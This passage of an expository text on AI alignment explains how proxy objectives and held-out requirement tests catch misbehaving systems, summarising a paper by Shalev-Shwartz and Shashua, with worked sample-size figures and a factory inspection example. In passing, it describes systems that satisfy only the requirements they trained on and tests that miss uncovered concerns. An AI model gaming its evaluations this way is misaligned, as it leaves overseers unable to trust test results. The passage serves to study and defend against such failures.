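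These bounds concern the system's preferences, not the designer's utility loss, but the factory owner can use similar reasoning to choose a set of distributions. Suppose she knows that 80% of plants that cut maintenance would pass an inspection, and that at least 90% of those that pass are safe. Then at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% are safe, so the risk is at most 28%, and cutting maintenance is worth at least 3.4. Adding machinery guarantees only 3, so she would now cut maintenance even under the cautious rule. If she knew only that at least 80% of the plants that pass are safe, the minimum would be 1.8 and she would add machinery. The minimum share of passing plants that are safe has to hold for plants that cut maintenance, and it may stop holding once managers learn what the inspector looks at.

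### Testing on held-out proxies

A designer who can't write one good proxy may be able to write many narrow ones and hold some out as a test. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) formalize this idea in *Alignment via Generalization*. Each proxy is a requirement with its own measure of loss, range of situations and threshold for acceptable loss. They assume a distribution over requirements and ask what share of the requirements a system violates.

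The thresholds stop a system from making up for one failure by doing better elsewhere. One example given is a self-driving car that learns to imitate people. Its average score could improve because it predicts ordinary driving on wide roads more accurately, even as it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. If avoiding hazards has its own threshold, better imitation on wide roads can't make up for missing it.

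To test a finished system, the designer draws fresh requirements at random, tries the system on a few situations for each, and accepts it only if it passes the test for every requirement. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and she wants to catch any system that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than 5% of requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show that testing 120 requirements with 35 situations each limits the chance of accepting such a system to 5%. With 35 situations, the system fails the test at least half the time for any requirement it violates by that much. Each randomly drawn requirement therefore has at least a 2.5% chance of exposing the system, and the chance that all 120 miss it is at most 0.975¹²⁰, or about 4.8%.

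It takes far more work to measure how much worse a system does on new requirements than on the ones it trained on. Their simplest method needs about 3,500 new requirements to estimate the gap in their measure of squared violations to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. A more refined method needs fewer test situations in total than the simplest one when the required accuracy is high. But they prove that, in the worst case, halving the permitted error always takes about four times as many requirements.

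They also propose a way to train systems on the requirements that are not held back. Each round gives more weight to the requirements the current system violates, then trains a new system. If some system could meet every requirement by a margin, and each round finds a nearly optimal system for its weights, a random mixture of the resulting systems will meet all the training requirements with high probability. This resembles Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, with every possible weighting of the requirements as the set of distributions. The guarantee applies to the mixture's average loss, so an individual system in it may still fail badly.

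Testing on held-out requirements catches a system that has learned to satisfy only the ones it trained on, but it can't reveal a concern that no requirement covers. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua stress that all their guarantees are relative to the chosen distribution. If only 1% of the factory owner's requirements concerned safety, a test of 120 would include none of them 30% of the time, and a plant that had cut maintenance could pass. A plant that violated only the safety requirements would also be within the 5% that the test allows. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could search for missing requirements, but it might miss the same concerns as the system it is testing. If the designer uses the results to choose between systems or improve one, she needs fresh requirements for the next test.
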